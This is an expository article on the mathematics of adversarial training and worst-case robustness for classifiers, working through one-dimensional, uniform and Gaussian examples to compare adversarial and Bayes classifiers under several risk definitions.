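# When adversarial training improves worst-case robustness, and what it assumes about the data

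## Adversarial risk, adversarial training and what counts as an improvement

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs are less likely to fool it. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Ordinary training adjusts the rule to classify as many known examples correctly as possible. Neural networks trained this way are often very accurate, but they are also fragile. In *An Analytical and Geometric Perspective on Adversarial Robustness*, García Trillos and Jacobs (2023) describe how an attacker can change a network's answer from "dog" to "cat" by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and they note that other kinds of classifier fail in the same way. Adversarial training runs such attacks during training and fits the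 classifier to the altered inputs.

Whether adversarial training helps depends on the network and the training algorithm. It also depends on the data, because on some distributions no classifier can do much better, and on how one defines an error under attack and an improvement.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each input is a single number x between −1 and 1. Inputs from −1/4 to 1/4 belong to class 0 and make up a tenth of the data. The rest belong to class 1, and within each class every value is equally likely. This distribution comes from *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024). Each class's weighted density is its density times its share of the data. The weighted densities are p0(x) = 1/5 where |x| ≤ 1/4 and p1(x) = 3/5 where 1/4 < |x| ≤ 1, and both are zero elsewhere.

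A two-class classifier can be described by the set A of inputs it assigns to class 1, called the positive region. The edge of A is the decision boundary. The obvious classifier here takes A to be everything outside [−1/4, 1/4]. Its decision boundary is the two points ±1/4, and it makes no errors on this data.

Now suppose an attacker can move each input by at most ε = 1/8, the attack radius, before the classifier receives it. An input at 0.2 belongs to class 0, but the attacker can push it to 0.3, where the classifier predicts class 1. There is only one sensible way to measure a push along a line, but for an image one has to choose a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For a small colour image with 3,072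 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74, so a radius means little unless the norm is also given.

### Two risks and two best classifiers

The standard risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on an unaltered input. Write P0(S) and P1(S) for the areas under p0 and p1 over a set S. Then

R(A) = P0(A) + P1(not A).

The adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed alteration makes the classifier err. To grow a set by ε is to add to it every point within distance ε, and

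Rε(A) = P0(A grown by ε) + P1(not A, grown by ε).

With the boundary at ±1/4, the attacker can fool the classifier on class-0 inputs beyond ±1/8, which have probability 0.05, and on class-1 inputs inside ±3/8, which have probability 0.15. The standard risk is 0 and the adversarial risk is 0.20. García Trillos and Jacobs write the adversarial risk as the standard risk plus the probability of correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the boundary. A classifier can have a lower adversarial risk either because it misclassifies fewer inputs or because fewer correctly classified inputs lie close to its boundary.

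The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest standard risk. Anyone who knows the distribution can write it down, because the best prediction at each point doesn't depend on the predictions elsewhere. It predicts class 1 where p1(x) exceeds p0(x), class 0 where p1(x) is smaller, and either class at a tie. In the example, this rule again puts the boundary at ±1/4.

The adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest adversarial risk for a given distribution and attack radius. In the example, it differs from the Bayes classifier and assigns class 1 to every number. An attack cannot change a constant prediction, and the rule errs only on class-0 inputs, so its standard and adversarial risks are both 0.10, half the adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier. Other classifiers are also optimal. As Frank points out, one can reassign any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 to class 0 without changing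 the adversarial risk, and reassigning the whole interval lowers the standard risk to 0.05. How much standard accuracy one loses for robustness therefore depends partly on which of several equally robust classifiers one picks.

The constant rule also shows that, for every distribution, the lowest achievable adversarial risk is at most the probability of the rarer class. Finding the exact minimum is harder because whether an input is safe depends on the predictions throughout the ball of radius ε around it, so we can't choose the best prediction one point at a time. The existence of a minimum also needs proof. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions that guarantee one, and corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the original paper.

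### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In practice the learner has a finite sample in place of p0 and p1, and a family of classifiers with adjustable parameters θ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the learner's task as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over changes δ of size at most ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

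Here y is the label of x, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to y. The learner solves the outer minimization against an attacker who solves the inner maximization. The solution would be an adversarial Bayes classifier if L counted errors, the average were over the whole distribution, and θ could express any classifier. Real adversarial training meets none of these conditions, and it only approximates the inner maximum.

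The training loop runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Attack the current model. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the ball around each input and take repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the result back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD.
3. Keep the original label for each altered input.
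4. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, then return to step 1 and attack the updated model.

Step 4 needs justification because the worst alteration changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst alteration still gives a direction that lowers the whole min-max objective, provided that the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks. Their evidence that the loop works anyway is that the loss on attacked training inputs fell steadily in their experiments.

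A similar loop already existed for spam filters. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) attack only the malicious examples, add each altered example that evades the filter to the training set with its original label, and retrain. They stop when the attack produces no new examples, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. They also prove that if the loop stops and the attack routine always finds the best attack, the loss on the enlarged training set is an upper bound on the adversarial loss on the original one. The bound is useful when it is small, but it covers only training examples, and a real attacker may find better attacks than the routine did.

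Step 3 assumes that an attacker's change to an input doesn't change its correct class. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker can move a class 0 input from 0.24 to 0.30. The loop then trains the classifier to predict class 0 at 0.30, even though every unaltered input there belongs to class 1.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether the move from 0.24 to 0.30 is an attack at all is a matter of definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by what one compares with the prediction at the altered input x′:

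- Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if the prediction at x′ differs from the prediction at the original input x.
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if the prediction at x′ differs from the true label of x.
- Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the prediction at x′ differs from the true label of x′. The error region is the set of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the true label, and the attacker's aim is to push x into it.

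All three definitions agree when the classifier is right about every original input and no allowed alteration changes the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) observes that a pair of nearby points with different labels is enough to make the definitions disagree. Any classifier that is right at both 0.24 and 0.30 has to change its prediction somewhere in between, which makes it vulnerable under the first two definitions but not under the error-region definition.

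The disagreement can reverse a ranking. The table gives the probability of a successful attack at ε = 1/8 in the running example, counting numbers below −1 or above 1 as class 1.

| Definition | Boundary at ±1/4 | Class 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.20 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Error region | 0 | 0.25 |

The constant rule scores 0.25 in the last row because its error region is the whole interval from −1/4 to 1/4. All the class-0 inputs lie inside that interval, and class-1 inputs with a total probability of 0.15 are close enough to be perturbed into it. Someone who adopts the error-region definition would therefore see replacing the Bayes classifier with the constant rule as strictly harmful.

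Measuring risk by prediction change can also make a classifier look safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1" on uniformly random strings of bits. If the learned rule checks 100 bits and the true rule checks only 10, then by their formulas an attacker needs about 50 bit flips on average to change the prediction, but at most 11 to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong. They recommend the error-region definition as the default and treat the other two as approximations for cases where nobody can look up the true label of x′.

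Suggala and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which changing x to x′ is adversarial only if the classifier is right at x, a reference classifier (for images, human judgement) gives x and x′ the same label, and the classifier is wrong at x′. They prove that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, minimising standard risk plus any multiple of this adversarial risk yields a Bayes classifier, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. This definition captures well what people want from an image classifier, but it is harder to train for because training sets have no human labels for the altered images.

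Most training methods, and the formula for Rε(A) above, keep the original label when the input is perturbed. "Adversarial risk" without a qualifier therefore means corrupted-instance risk, and results about the error region need a separate name.

### Three things that "improves" can mean

Experiments most often compare an adversarially trained network with the same network trained ordinarily. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a one-step attack, while the adversarially trained one kept 95.6% against that kind of attack and 89.3% against the strongest in their tests. Such a gain is real, but the ordinary network may simply have been a poor classifier near the data. A more demanding comparison is with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate rule, to see whether robustness requires giving it up. Finally,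 comparing the result with the lowest achievable adversarial risk shows how much any method could still gain.

Whether a training run counts as an improvement can depend on which of the three baselines is used. Suppose that ordinary training in the running example leaves the boundary at ±0.30, which gives an adversarial risk of 0.24. If adversarial training moves the boundary to ±0.25, the risk falls to 0.20. This is lower than the ordinary network's risk, equal to the Bayes classifier's, and twice the minimum of 0.10.

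For realistic images the Bayes classifier is usually unknown. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) fitted probability models to photographs of faces and to digits, then drew new, somewhat blurry images from the models, for which they could compute the Bayes classifier. When all components of the model had the same small amount of noise, the mean ℓ2 size of the change needed to alter the classification of a face as smiling or unsmiling was 3.14 for the Bayes classifier and 0.86 for a convolutional network trained on the same data. The network could therefore have become much more robust without departing from the Bayes classifier. With other data, the Bayes classifier can itself be vulnerable. For male and female faces, adding one much noisier component to each class's model reduced the mean change needed to alter the Bayes classifier's decision from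 3.3 to 0.9.

"The Bayes classifier" may also be ambiguous, because several classifiers can minimize standard risk. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives an example in which all the data lie on a line segment in a larger space and the label depends on which half of the segment an input is in. A boundary that crosses the segment at its midpoint but runs almost parallel to it classifies every data point correctly, yet a tiny sideways step off the segment can take any of them across the boundary. A boundary at right angles to the segment has the same standard risk, and sideways steps never cross it. For a related model with Gaussian data on a low-dimensional subspace, Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from a random start will with high probability reach a Bayes classifier whose adversarial risk (on their stricter definition) is at least 0.95.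 This leaves room for adversarial training to improve robustness even with unlimited data, and the fair benchmark is the most robust Bayes classifier.

These comparisons all depend on how much of the data distribution's probability lies within ε of each decision boundary. Suggala and colleagues give a condition under which a Bayes classifier is already as robust as possible: its prediction stays the same throughout the ε-ball around almost every input. If no Bayes classifier meets this condition, a large enough weight on adversarial risk makes the optimal classifier differ from every Bayes classifier.

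*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) shows how much adversarial risk can differ between two distributions. In both, inputs are uniformly distributed over the d-dimensional unit cube and the Bayes classifier has zero standard risk. If the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk in the ℓ∞ norm is 2ε, or about 0.06 for ε = 8/255. No classifier can do better, because each class-0 input within 2ε of the boundary has a class-1 partner exactly 2ε away. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where any prediction is wrong for one of the two.

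If the label depends instead on whether the average of all coordinates exceeds 1/2, the attacker can shift that average by ε, and the average of thousands of independent coordinates is seldom more than ε from 1/2. Ding and colleagues show that the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²), or about 0.92 for d = 3,072 and the same ε. A rule that ignores its input is a large improvement by this measure, with an adversarial risk of 0.5 on this distribution, but it is right only half the time.

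## What moving a decision boundary does to adversarial risk

When a decision boundary moves, some inputs that an attacker could push across it become too far away to push across, and others that were safe become close enough. Adversarial risk falls if the inputs that become safe have more total probability than those that become exposed. The maximum reduction depends on where the boundary started.

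### Attacks prevented and attacks created

As before, the adversarial risk of a classifier with positive region A is

Rε(A) = P0(A grown by ε) + P1(not A, grown by ε).

An input that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration counts too, as an attack of size zero.

Suppose the classifier switches its prediction from class 0 to class 1 on a set S, so that A becomes A ∪ S. The attacker can move each input only within the ball of radius ε around it.

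- To fool the classifier on a class-0 input, the attacker needs a point in the ball where the prediction is class 1. The switch provides one for the first time if the ball meets S but not A. The probability of these inputs is the attacks created.
- On a class-1 input, the attacker needs a point where the prediction is class 0. The switch removes the last such point if the ball met the complement of A only inside S. The probability of these inputs is the attacks prevented.

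Nothing changes for any other input, so

Rε(A ∪ S) − Rε(A) = attacks created − attacks prevented,

and the risk falls exactly when the attacks prevented exceed the attacks created. This is true in any dimension and for any norm. Removing a set from A works the same way with the classes exchanged, and Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, write the condition in that form.

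In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, S is the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and adding it to A gives the constant rule. This change protects all the class-1 inputs inside ±3/8, which have probability 0.15. It exposes only the class-0 inputs inside ±1/8, which have probability 0.05, because the attacker could already fool the classifier on the other class-0 inputs. The risk therefore falls by 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.10.

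If S is far from A, it prevents no attacks unless it contains a whole ball of radius ε, and it exposes the class-0 inputs around it either way. Filling a gap in A does less harm. On a line, if a gap between two parts of A has width 2ε or less, every class-0 input in it is already vulnerable, so filling it creates no new attacks. Frank proves that on a line, if the data have a density, any adversarial Bayes classifier can be replaced with an equally robust one in which every interval of either class is longer than 2ε.

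In high dimensions, creating a small island can expose a much larger volume to attack than it protects. Morris and colleagues consider removing a ball of radius r + ε from A. The removal protects class-0 inputs within r of the centre that were open to attack, but it can expose class-1 inputs out to a distance of r + 2ε. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r + 2ε has (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the volume of a ball of radius r. With r = 10ε, the ratio is 1.44 in two dimensions and about 80 million in a hundred. The removal can still reduce adversarial risk, but only if class-1 inputs are very rare in the outer shell or were already open to attack.

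### Shifting a threshold

The simplest boundary is a single threshold t on a line, with class 1 predicted to the right of it. The attacker can fool the classifier on class-0 inputs above t − ε and on class-1 inputs below t + ε. If t moves left by a small distance h, the class-1 inputs in a strip of width h at t + ε become safe, and the class-0 inputs in a strip of width h at t − ε become exposed. The slope of the risk is therefore

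dRε/dt = p1(t + ε) − p0(t − ε).

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derive the same expression by nudging one endpoint of an optimal classifier. The slope of the adversarial risk depends on the class-1 density a distance ε to the right of the threshold and the class-0 density a distance ε to the left, whereas the slope of the standard risk, p1(t) − p0(t), depends on the densities at the threshold itself. Knowing how the classes overlap at the boundary is therefore not enough to tell which way to move it to reduce adversarial risk.

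Take two normal distributions with variance 1 and equal weights, class 0 centred at −1 and class 1 at 1, and let ε = 0.5. At t = 0.5 the slope is p1(1) − p0(0) = 0.199 − 0.121 = 0.078, so moving left lowers the risk. Moving the threshold to 0 has these effects:

- It prevents attacks on class-1 inputs between 0.5 and 1, which have probability 0.0957.
- It creates attacks on class-0 inputs between −0.5 and 0, which have probability 0.0749.
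- The adversarial risk falls by the difference, from 0.3293 to 0.3085.

At t = 0 the two densities in the slope formula are equal, so moving the threshold further brings no more gain. This threshold is also the Bayes classifier. Frank shows that for two such distributions it has the lowest possible adversarial risk as long as ε is at most half the distance between the means, which here is 1. This result depends on symmetry. With unequal weights or variances, the Bayes classifier and the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk generally differ.

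In a second example, moving the threshold away from the Bayes classifier's does reduce adversarial risk, but only slightly. Frank considers the weighted densities p0(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p1(x) = (1 − x)/3 on the interval from −1 to 1. Class 1 is now more common on the left, so the classifier predicts class 1 below a threshold b, and the slope of the adversarial risk is p0(b + ε) − p1(b − ε). The densities cross at the Bayes threshold, 1/3, where the slope for ε = 0.2 is 0.256 − 0.289 = −0.033. The risk therefore falls as the threshold moves right, until it reaches (1 + ε)/3 = 0.4. The move protects points with total probability 0.0185 from attack and exposes points with total probability 0.0174. The risk drops only from 0.3211 to 0.3200, and by Frank's calculation no classifier does better at this radius.

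In more than one dimension, the effect of moving a boundary also depends on its shape. If A is a ball of radius r and the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm, moving its surface outward protects class-1 inputs on a sphere of radius r − ε and exposes class-0 inputs on a larger sphere of radius r + ε. At an optimal smooth boundary, the two class densities must be equal after each is multiplied by the area of its sphere. For r = 10ε in ten dimensions, the outer sphere has about six times the area of the inner one, so shrinking the ball slightly would lower the adversarial risk unless the class-1 density on the inner sphere is at least about six times the class-0 density on the outer one. García Trillos and Murray conclude that optimal boundaries tend to be shorter and smoother when the attacker is stronger.

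Adversarial training also makes neural networks more robust on some inputs and less robust on others. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the decision boundary moves closer to many vulnerable inputs during training.

### Standard error and boundary error

Splitting adversarial risk into standard risk and the probability of correctly classified inputs near the boundary shows what kind of gain a move brings. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second part the boundary error:

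adversarial risk = standard risk + boundary error.

The boundary error is the class-0 probability in a strip of width ε just outside the set A plus the class-1 probability in a strip of width ε just inside it. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) divides this sum by ε and treats the result as a perimeter, a length of boundary weighted by the data near it. Minimising adversarial risk over all classifiers is then exactly equivalent to minimising standard risk plus ε times this perimeter.

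The table applies the split to the three moves worked out above.

| Move | Standard risk | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at ±1/4 to class 1 everywhere, ε = 1/8 | 0 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Normal distributions, threshold 0.5 to 0, ε = 0.5 | 0.1877 → 0.1587 | 0.1417 → 0.1499 | 0.3293 → 0.3085 |
| Linear densities, threshold 1/3 to 0.4, ε = 0.2 | 0.2222 → 0.2233 | 0.0989 → 0.0967 | 0.3211 → 0.3200 |

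With the normal distributions, the boundary error goes up. The classifier becomes more robust only because it becomes more accurate, and ordinary training that found the Bayes threshold would have made it just as robust. The other two moves give up accuracy to get the boundary farther from the data. Someone who sees only the adversarial risk before and after training cannot tell these cases apart.

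Boundary susceptibility is the probability that an attack can change the classifier's prediction. Measuring it doesn't require labels, unlike measuring boundary error, which excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses boundary susceptibility to bound excess adversarial risk, where excess risk is the amount by which a risk exceeds the standard risk of the Bayes classifier. For every classifier and distribution, the excess adversarial risk is at most the excess standard risk plus the boundary susceptibility, and at least half that sum.

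The upper bound holds because boundary error is never larger than boundary susceptibility. The lower bound holds because a classifier can be wrong more often than right near its boundary only where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier, and the excess standard risk already accounts for those places. At the Bayes threshold of the linear example, the excess standard risk is 0 and the susceptibility is 0.178, so the excess adversarial risk of 0.099 lies between the bounds of 0.089 and 0.178. Because the bounds differ by at most a factor of two, a classifier gets close to the Bayes risk under attack only if it is accurate and keeps its boundary away from the data.

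One can also read a change to A as an exchange of boundary. Removing a set E from A erases the stretch of the old boundary inside E and adds the edge of E that lies inside A. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, track this exchange by dividing the space into thirteen regions according to where a point lies relative to A and E and whether the attacker can push it across their edges. Suppose the class-0 density exceeds the class-1 density by more than δ everywhere in E. Their inequality then implies that the removal lowers adversarial risk whenever

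boundary error erased + δ × (volume of A ∩ E) > boundary error added + a correction,

where the correction covers class-0 inputs that lie in E, just outside A, and remain open to attack. The volume term is the guaranteed gain in accuracy. It does not depend on ε, while the boundary terms vanish as ε shrinks, so against a weak enough attacker it pays to correct any sizeable region where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier.

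### When no move can help

Training usually extends A in one place and cuts it back in another. This combination can lower the adversarial risk only if the addition or the removal would lower it alone. So if no pure addition to A and no pure removal from A lowers the adversarial risk, no classifier has a lower adversarial risk than A.

The proof uses a property called submodularity. For any two positive regions A and B,

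Rε(A ∪ B) + Rε(A ∩ B) ≤ Rε(A) + Rε(B).

To see why, take a class-0 input and count how many of the sets on each side its ball meets.

1. If the ball meets A ∩ B, it meets all four sets, and the count is 2 on both sides.
2. If it meets A ∪ B but not A ∩ B, the count is 1 on the left and 1 or 2 on the right.
3. If it misses A ∪ B, the count is 0 on both sides.

For a class-1 input, the same argument applies to the complements, since the complement of a union is the intersection of the complements and vice versa. The left side is no larger than the right side for any input, so it is no larger on average.

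If some classifier B has a lower adversarial risk than A, the right side of the inequality is less than 2Rε(A), so at least one of the terms on the left, Rε(A ∪ B) or Rε(A ∩ B), is less than Rε(A). A pure addition lowers the risk of A in the first case and a pure removal does in the second, which proves the contrapositive of the claim.

Rearranging the inequality gives a little more:

(gain from the addition alone) + (gain from the removal alone) ≥ gain from doing both.

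The better of the two therefore achieves at least half as much alone as the combination does. Frank uses the same inequality to show that the union and intersection of two adversarial Bayes classifiers are also adversarial Bayes classifiers.

However, the additions and removals may have to be large. With the earlier linear densities and ε raised to 0.3, the risk has a local minimum of 0.3756 at b = 0.433. Adding everything to the right of this threshold to A prevents attacks with probability 0.125 and creates attacks with probability 0.083, which lowers the risk to 0.3333. A method that only makes small changes to the threshold would stop at 0.433 and not reach this lower risk.

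Bungert and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the classifier can give each point a score between 0 and 1 instead of a definite class. With the right extension of the adversarial risk to scores, the problem becomes convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and assigning classes by whether an optimal score exceeds a suitable level gives an optimal classifier. In the example, raising the score slightly over the whole interval to the right of the threshold immediately lowers the risk. This result applies to optimization over all possible score functions and does not carry over to the parameters of a neural network, where the training problem is generally not convex.

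### Why little is left to gain from a Bayes classifier

The gain of 0.0011 in the linear example is small for a general reason. Let t be a Bayes threshold with class 1 on the right, and suppose that the densities are smooth. Since p0(t) = p1(t), the slope of the adversarial risk is

p1(t + ε) − p0(t − ε) ≈ ε(p0′(t) + p1′(t)),

where a prime denotes a derivative. The slope is of order ε. As the threshold moves, the slope itself changes at a rate of about c = p1′(t) − p0′(t), which is positive if the densities cross at an angle. Writing p = p0 + p1 for the total density, the slope reaches zero after a shift of about ε|p′(t)|/c, and the total gain is about

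ε² p′(t)² / (2c).

Both the slope and the distance over which it applies are proportional to ε, so the gain is proportional to ε². García Trillos and Murray note that the threshold initially moves towards the side where the total density is lower. If the total density is flat at the boundary, the ε² term in the gain is also zero.

The attack adds much more risk than moving the boundary can remove. The boundary error of the Bayes classifier is about ε p(t), while the possible gain is of order ε², so halving the attack radius halves the boundary error but divides the gain by four. For the linear densities the gain is exactly ε²/36, which at ε = 0.2 is about one per cent of the boundary error. The loss in accuracy equals the gain, so the boundary error has to fall by twice as much as the adversarial risk, as the last row of the table shows.

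This calculation considers only small shifts, so a very different classifier might do better. In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray prove that shifting the thresholds of the Bayes classifier gives the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier for small enough ε, if the densities have continuous derivatives and cross at finitely many points with different slopes. They prove a similar result in higher dimensions, assuming the boundary stays smooth as it shifts. Morris and colleagues prove a related result without assuming that the optimal boundary is smooth. Under their conditions on the densities, the optimal boundary in any bounded region lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, or within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

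Larger gains are possible when one of the assumptions fails:

- **The densities jump.** In the first example, the class-1 density drops from 3/5 to zero at ±1/4. For any ε up to 1/8, moving the boundary inward by ε cuts the risk from 1.6ε to 0.8ε, so the gain is of the same order as the damage.
- **The classes alternate on the scale of ε.** Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. Every input is within ε of the other class, and the Bayes classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. Predicting class 1 everywhere prevents all attacks on class-1 inputs and creates none, because the attacker could already fool the classifier on every class-0 input. The risk falls to 1/2.
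- **There are several Bayes classifiers.** If the densities are equal over a whole region, or the region contains no data, the boundary can cross it anywhere without affecting the standard risk. Moving it to a place with less data nearby then saves an amount of order ε. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under regularity conditions, optimal robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter as ε goes to zero.
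- **The attack radius is too large.** For the linear densities, Frank finds that the constant rule overtakes the best threshold once ε exceeds √(3/2) − 1, or about 0.22.

A trained classifier may also not be a Bayes classifier. Its boundary then lies where one class is denser than the other, and the slope of the risk does not vanish as ε goes to zero. Adversarial training can then gain a lot, as it does with the normal distributions above, but for a very small ε nearly all of that gain is an improvement in accuracy.

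### The same accounting for the error region

All the calculations so far keep the original label when the attacker moves an input. The error-region definition uses the true label of the altered input instead. Suppose that every point has a definite true label, and let E be the error region. Diochnos and colleagues define the risk as the probability that an input lies within ε of E, or

error-region risk = P0(E grown by ε) + P1(E grown by ε).

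Suppose a move of the boundary changes the error region, which counts errors on both classes in the same way, from E to E′. The move prevents attacks on inputs whose perturbation ball met E but misses E′, and creates attacks on inputs whose ball missed E but meets E′. If E′ is part of E, the move creates no attacks and so cannot raise the risk. Moving the boundary towards the true one therefore raises the risk only if it overshoots and produces errors on the other side.

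The table compares the two definitions in the first example, where the true boundary is at ±0.25 and ε = 1/8.

| Learned boundary | Adversarial risk (original label) | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| ±0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ±0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Moving from ±0.30 to ±0.25 lowers both risks. Moving further to ±0.20 lowers the adversarial risk again but raises the error-region risk from 0 to 0.22. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) makes the general point that only the adversarial risk can be positive for a perfect classifier.

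The error-region risk also depends little on the size of the error region. As the learned boundary approaches ±0.25 from outside, the error region shrinks to almost nothing, but the risk falls only from 0.26 to about 0.20, because nearby inputs on either side can still be perturbed into the region. The risk drops to zero when the last errors disappear.

In this example, adversarial training with the original labels works against the error-region goal. The adversarial risk is lowest, at 0.10, when the boundary is at ±1/8. With this boundary, the classifier misclassifies every input between 1/8 and 1/4 from the centre, and the error-region risk is 0.25.

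## Distributions for which the best boundary moves, and how far

For some distributions the best boundary under attack is the Bayes boundary itself, and for others it lies several attack radii away. Anyone who knows the weighted densities p0 and p1 can often work out which. For inputs on a line, Frank gives a procedure:

1. List every threshold where the slope of the adversarial risk is zero. Strike out those where the slope is falling, because they are local maxima. If a density jumps somewhere, add the points at distance ε from the jump.
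2. Form every classifier that has its boundaries at listed points and whose intervals and gaps are all longer than 2ε. Add the two constant rules.
3. Compute the adversarial risk of each and keep the lowest.

### Where the Bayes boundary stays best

For Frank's two normal distributions with equal weights and equal variances, the Bayes threshold stays optimal until ε reaches half the distance between the means. The attacker can move each class towards the other by ε, so the threshold's risk under attack equals its risk on unaltered data whose means are 2ε closer together. When ε equals half the distance, the shifted classes coincide and the threshold's risk is 0.5. From that ε upwards, no classifier has lower risk than a constant prediction.

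In Frank's next example, the inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the probability of class 1 jumps from 1/4 for negative inputs to 3/4 for positive ones. For any threshold between −ε and ε, the class-1 density a distance ε to the right and the class-0 density a distance ε to the left are both 3/8. The adversarial risk is therefore the same for every threshold in this range, 1/4 + 3ε/4. Adversarial training cannot improve on the Bayes threshold, 0, until ε passes 1/3, where rules that always predict one class have the same risk, 1/2. It can still reduce accuracy, because the tied thresholds differ in standard risk. With ε = 0.2, the standard risk is 0.25 at the Bayes threshold and 0.30 at either end of the range.

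If the classes are more than 2ε apart, assigning each point to the class whose inputs are nearer gives zero adversarial risk in any dimension. An attacked input is at most ε from its own class and more than ε from the other, so the prediction stays correct. If ordinary training leaves the boundary almost touching one of the classes, adversarial training can remove a large adversarial risk without reducing accuracy.

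### Unequal class frequencies

Now let one class be more common. Give class 1 the weight 0.7 and the distribution N(1, 1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and give class 0 the weight 0.3 and the distribution N(−1, 1). The Bayes threshold, where the weighted densities cross, is −½ ln(7/3) = −0.424. Under attack, the slope is zero where the class-1 density at t + ε equals the class-0 density at t − ε. Taking logarithms gives

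t = −ln(7/3) / (2(1 − ε)),

which is −0.847 for ε = 0.5, twice as far from zero as the Bayes threshold. The move protects class-1 inputs between −0.347 and 0.076, which have probability 0.062, and exposes class-0 inputs between −1.347 and −0.924, which have probability 0.050. The adversarial risk falls from 0.265 to 0.253, and the standard risk rises from 0.139 to 0.154.

The boundary moves because the attack makes x less informative about the class, so the class frequencies matter more. As ε approaches 1, the threshold tends to minus infinity and the classifier assigns nearly every input to the more common class.

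| ε | Best threshold | Adversarial risk at the Bayes threshold | Lowest adversarial risk | Standard risk at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.530 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 | −0.847 | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.154 |
| 0.8 | −2.118 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.261 |

At ε = 0.8 the gain is substantial, but the best classifier misclassifies about 87% of unaltered class-0 inputs. Its adversarial risk is barely below 0.3, the risk of always predicting class 1.

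These figures come from comparing thresholds with one another. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that no classifier of any shape does better. Their theorem covers any number of dimensions, provided that the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm, both classes have the same spherical spread, and ε is less than half the distance between the means. The proof turns an arbitrary classifier into a threshold rule without raising its risk:

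1. Of all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when one grows it by ε. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.
2. Replace the region where the classifier predicts class 0 by a half-space that has the same probability under the class-1 distribution. The attacker then fools the classifier on no more class-1 inputs than before. Do the same for the other region with the classes exchanged.
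3. The two half-spaces face in opposite directions along the line through the means. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a half-space facing this way captures at least as much of class 0 as any other region with the same share of class 1. It follows that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space.
4. Shrink them until they just meet. The result is a threshold rule.

Only the threshold is left to choose. Against any threshold, the attacker can do no more than shift each class by ε towards the other, so the lowest adversarial risk is the Bayes risk of the same problem with the means shifted this way. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, this is the non-adversarial problem with means at ±0.5.

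The replacement in steps 2 to 4 doesn't raise the standard risk either. The thresholds from −0.424 to −0.847 therefore give every best compromise between the two risks at ε = 0.5, and even a neural network with unlimited data cannot improve on any of them. With equal weights, the two ends of this range coincide, so a single threshold minimizes both risks.

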